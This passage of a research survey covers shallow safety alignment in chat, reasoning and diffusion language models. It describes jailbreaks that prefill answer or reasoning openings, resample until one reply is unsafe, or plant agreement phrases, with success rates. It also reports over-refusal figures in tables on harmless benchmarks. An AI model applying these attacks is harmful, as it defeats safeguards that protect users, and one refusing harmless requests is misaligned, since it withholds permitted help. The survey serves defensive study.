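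Liu and colleagues write that TrajGuard is currently restricted to open-weight models because it needs access to hidden states. That is true for outside researchers, but a company that runs a closed model, or hosts an open-weight one for others, can read the model's hidden states and use any of the defences in this section.

Customers who reach a model only through a provider's service have fewer options. They can run a guard on the text they receive, but they cannot use a probe if the service does not expose hidden states. Rethinking worked on Claude Sonnet 4 through such a service because customers could write part of the model's answer, which Anthropic's newer models do not allow.

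Recovery training, by contrast, changes the weights, so every downloaded copy keeps its protection until someone trains it away.

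## Reasoning models and diffusion models

Most of the experiments so far used fairly small chat models that start their answer immediately and write it from left to right. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before the answer, and diffusion language models do not have to write from left to right. Both have a version of the same weakness, which helps show what causes it.

### Reasoning before the answer

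A reasoning model writes its reasoning, a marker that ends the reasoning, and then the answer. An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying at its first token, while a reasoning model can first write hundreds of tokens about what the request is for, and its answer then depends on those tokens too.

Reasoning before answering should help most with disguised requests. In an example from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a user asks, in a simple letter code, for help evading the police. The o1 model decodes the request in its reasoning, recognises what the user wants, and refuses. A model that answers at once might recognise it too late to refuse.

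But if the first sentence of the reasoning determines its conclusion, the weakness has only moved from the start of the answer to the start of the reasoning. Anyone who can write that sentence then has much the same control as someone who supplies the opening of an answer.

### Teaching a model its safety rules

Deliberative alignment trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and puts the relevant rules into its instructions. The model writes reasoning and answers for a set of requests, and a second model, also given the rules, filters them. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on the examples that passed the filter, so it has to learn what the rules say. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the second model to provide the reward.

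Training a model to recall and apply rules should change its behavior further into the output than training on plain refusals does. The model would not otherwise have written many of the tokens that recall or apply a rule, so these tokens should produce large gradients well beyond the first few positions.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attacks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison does not show how much the rules contributed.

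According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), this was the first method to align reasoning models with selected examples of reasoning, and SafeChain and STAR-1 followed a similar strategy. *STAR-1* (2025) supplied concrete rules and data that earlier work had not published, including written policies for eight categories of harm and about 1,000 training examples.

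Many successors train a weaker model, the student, on reasoning from a stronger one, the teacher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested seven teachers with six students and found that larger teachers did not reliably produce safer students. Many harmful requests that got an unsafe response on a single try got safe responses more than half the time when sampled eight times. The students are therefore still vulnerable to an attacker who repeats a request until one response is unsafe.

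On unsafe responses, the student also had the lowest average KL divergence from the same model before this training. Pathmanathan and Huang used a related measure to build a defence that picks, out of eight responses, the one whose final hidden state is least similar to the earlier model's. The defence cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. It also lowered scores by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge, which is more than the "minimal" loss the paper describes.

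### Where the reasoning settles the outcome

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had four open models write five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests, then sampled five answers from each piece. Answers that shared their reasoning agreed much more closely than answers that shared only the request, so the reasoning affects whether these models refuse.

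They then picked 32 requests per model for which the outcome depended almost entirely on the reasoning, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, and regenerated everything that followed. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request about identity theft, two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a second model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

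In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the outcome settled more gradually than in the DeepSeek model, which learned by imitation and has no documented safety training of its own. One would hope for this difference given their training, but Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the models also differ in size, so training may not be the only reason.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) are more pessimistic in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They used a probe on the hidden state of the first reasoning token to predict whether four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, would refuse. Its scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The token itself was almost no help in predicting refusal. The signal in the hidden states was weak through most of the request and rose sharply at the end, much like the signals Leong and colleagues found in the template tokens before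 an answer.

The researchers also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled eight final responses from each fragment. They measured disagreement as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[4q(1-q)\big]$$

where $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight. Complete agreement gives 0, and eight coin tosses would give 0.875 on average. All four models scored below 0.2. Changes of direction in the reasoning, from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance or back, also mattered little. Between 71% and 92% of them had no statistically significant effect on the final response.

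The two studies' findings can be reconciled. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their requests, and for most of those the model would do the same thing however it reasoned. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for between 3% and 30% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. Yamaguchi and colleagues searched for requests where reasoning mattered. Also, a clearly harmful request makes a refusal predictable however the model reaches it, so the probe's success does not prove that the model has already decided.

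The end of the reasoning can also be a weak point. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to estimate from a hidden state how likely a model was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, this estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. In well-aligned models, it fell little or not at all. Disabling 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the estimate, brought attack success rates below 10%.

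The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary conversations, so it may have learned to detect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. Even so, these models could represent harm throughout their reasoning and still begin a compliant answer. Struppek and colleagues saw the reverse, harmful reasoning followed by a refusal. The reasoning therefore only partly determines how the answer starts.

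### Safer models that refuse more

Ri and colleagues also tested whether safety training for reasoning models helps them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The table shows two of the methods, STAR-1 and ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe trains a model on safety reasoning that the model itself wrote while researchers steered it towards refusal. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the odds of refusing a harmful request divided by the odds of refusing a harmless one.

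| Model | Extra training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 26.5% | 44.9% | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ThinkSafe | 18.8% | 52.3% | 3.9 |

The models' willingness to refuse changed greatly, but their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones hardly changed. STAR-1 even made GPT-OSS-20B much more compliant. The rates are worse than on standard tests because the researchers chose unusually hard requests. Still, the results offer little support for the idea that reasoning about safety makes models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, as OpenAI reported for o1.

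### Assessing the request first

SafeThinker and ShallowDefend both add a step that assesses the request to models with seven to eight billion parameters. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this without written reasoning. A small classifier uses the model's hidden states to sort requests into three groups. Requests that look harmful get a fixed refusal. Those that look harmless go to a copy of the model trained on the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. For uncertain requests, the original and the copy choose each token together, and the copy takes over when their probabilities differ too much.

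On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attacks that supplied the first 10 tokens of the answer succeeded 81.5% of the time without the defence and 3.3% with it. With 40 tokens, the rates were 68.5% and 4.5%. The recovery training accounts for most of this reduction, since only 0.6% of attacks at either length succeeded against the trained copy alone. The full system did better than the copy alone against attacks that change only the request. One such attack, which nests the request in layers of fiction, succeeded 6.6% of the time against the copy alone and never against the full system.

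Fang and colleagues also tested SafeDecoding, which promotes refusals in the first two tokens, against attacks that supply the start of the model's answer. With 20 tokens supplied, attacks on Llama still succeeded more than 80% of the time, so a defence that acts only on the opening fails when the attacker has already written it.

SafeThinker had little effect on harmless tasks. Llama's conversation score fell from 6.56 to 6.39 out of 10 and its accuracy on database queries fell from 97.0% to 92.9%, while its mathematics score barely changed. None of these tasks sounds dangerous, so they are a weak test for mistaken refusals.

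*ShallowDefend* has the model write down its assessment and decision before each reply, to resist attacks spread over several messages. The paper tests two rewards. One is the rule that checks only the written decision. The other comes from a judge model that reads the reply, and it also allows the model to redirect the user to something safe. XSTest and XSB, in the table, are sets of harmless requests that a cautious model may refuse.

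| Model | Version | Safe replies, average of five tests | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format only, rule version | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained with rule | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained with judge | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
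| Qwen3-8B | Format only, rule version | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained with rule | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained with judge | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The paper describes the drawback as "somewhat higher over-refusal", a mild phrase for a model that refuses more than half of the XSB requests. General abilities look unchanged in tests, but those tests don't use the chat format, so the model never writes its decision. In conversation, Llama's quality score fell from 6.20 to 5.86 with the rule and 5.21 with the judge, while Qwen's rose.

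The paper's KL measurements showed that training changed the assessment and the decision much more than the reply. Without the decision line, Llama trained with the judge reward did worse against human-written attacks than the original model. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly made the model's refusals less accurate. The written decision therefore seems to contribute more to safety than the assessment before it, which is consistent with what Ri and colleagues found.

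The method protects well against repeated sampling. In 1,248 samples per model, with varied settings, the trained versions almost never switched to a decision to comply. The method was less effective when the researchers forced a decision to refuse and then added the first tokens of a harmful reply. A handful of these tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama lost its protection gradually, but after longer openings the trained Qwen was hardly safer than the untrained one. The paper treats this attack as outside its scope because it assumes that attackers control only the user's messages.

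### How diffusion models write

A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of masks, which are placeholders for tokens. At each step, it reads the request and the whole row of masks and tokens, then predicts a token for every masked position at once. The software accepts some of these predictions and leaves the other positions masked for later. If $C$ is the set of positions accepted at a step, the token at position $i$ becomes

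$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_v P(v \mid \text{request, current row}) & \text{if } i \in C \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A model that writes a 128-token answer in 32 steps adds an average of four tokens per step. Training is similar. The software masks a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to restore them.

An ordinary chat model writes the tokens of its answer in order, but a diffusion model can write the hundredth token first. With diffusion models, researchers can therefore ask whether safety depends on when the model fixes a token or on the token's position in the answer.

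### Early steps and early positions

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied LLaDA and Dream, two open diffusion models with 8 and 7 billion parameters. They tracked when and where "sorry" and "can't" became the model's leading prediction. For both words, this happened most often within the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions.

They also placed a short phrase in the answer before the first step and let the model fill in the rest. They used a phrase of agreement for aligned models and a refusal for base models. The table shows attack success rates on StrongREJECT, with columns for the phrase's position as a share of a 128-token answer.

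| Model | Phrase | None | 1% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, aligned | Agreement | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream, aligned | Agreement | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA, base | Refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream, base | Refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

A refusal three quarters of the way through the answer still halved the base LLaDA's rate. This could not happen in a model that writes from left to right, because later text cannot affect what comes before it. Wang and colleagues call this sensitivity to whatever the model fixes first "shallow-step alignment". But every phrase was in place from the start, so the table shows that position clearly matters, without testing the effect of when a phrase is fixed.

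A second experiment varied the timing. If "sorry" or "can't" was the leading prediction for any position at a chosen step, the software immediately locked the word in at that position. In the base models, doing this at the earliest steps lowered the attack success rate, but doing it after the eighth step had little effect. The effect may have weakened partly because of the test's design, since the software changed nothing when neither word was a leading prediction.

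Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, reached a different conclusion about position. In their tests on LLaDA, a phrase of agreement at the start led to short answers that soon turned back into refusals, while phrases typical of instructions worked better the later they appeared. However, they used different phrases at the start and in the middle, so the wording may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues kept the phrase the same, which makes theirs the better test of position.

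### Whether left-to-right writing is the cause

Diffusion models can generate tokens in any order, but in practice they mostly work from left to right. Xie and colleagues found that the average position of LLaDA's new tokens rose almost linearly from step to step. In normal use, the tokens generated in the first steps are therefore largely the ones in the first positions, so finding refusals in the first steps is nearly the same result as finding them in the first positions.

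Separating the effect of a token's position from the effect of when it is filled in requires forcing a different order. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) did this in *A2D*. They rebuilt harmful answers to 150 requests one token at a time and, following Qi and colleagues, measured the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of LLaDA at each step. They filled the positions from left to right, in order of the model's confidence, and at random. In all three cases, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and then fell quickly, even though the early tokens in the random order could be anywhere in the answer.

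This pattern can therefore occur without left-to-right writing. As with ordinary models, though, part of the fall may only reflect that later tokens are easier to predict. The results with supplied phrases are stronger evidence, because an aligned diffusion model often completes a harmful answer once part of the text suggests one.

In both kinds of model, tokens already in place constrain the rest. Autoregressive consistency may be one case of a wider tendency to make a text agree with itself. Diffusion models also count against the explanation by Bach and colleagues that early tokens get stronger gradients because less text precedes them, since diffusion training masks tokens at random and so has no fixed order. Position may still matter in diffusion models because they learned from human writing, where the opening usually indicates what follows.

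### Refusals that fade before they are fixed

A diffusion model can also predict refusal words and then drop them before any refusal appears in the text. Wang and colleagues looked for such words among the leading predictions at the first 16 positions. Refusal words appeared there at some step in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the model put one into the text in only 4.1% of them, compared with 98% of safe answers. These words stayed among the leading predictions for an average of 21 steps in safe answers and 7 in unsafe ones.

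Their remedy locks in a refusal word early if its signal stays strong for three steps in a row. On HarmBench, this lowered the attack success rate from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream, with almost no change in performance on mathematics or news classification. They did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Training helped more. Jeung and colleagues mask random parts of harmful answers and teach the model to put an end-of-text token in every gap, much as Yuan and colleagues taught ordinary models to predict "sorry" throughout a harmful answer. One attack on diffusion models, which surrounds the gaps with harmful text, succeeded 82.9% of the time on the original LLaDA, 79.6% after training on ordinary refusals, and 1.3% after the end-of-text training. The trained models refused none of the harmless requests in XSTest, and LLaDA's mathematics score fell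 only from 41.4 to 40.6.
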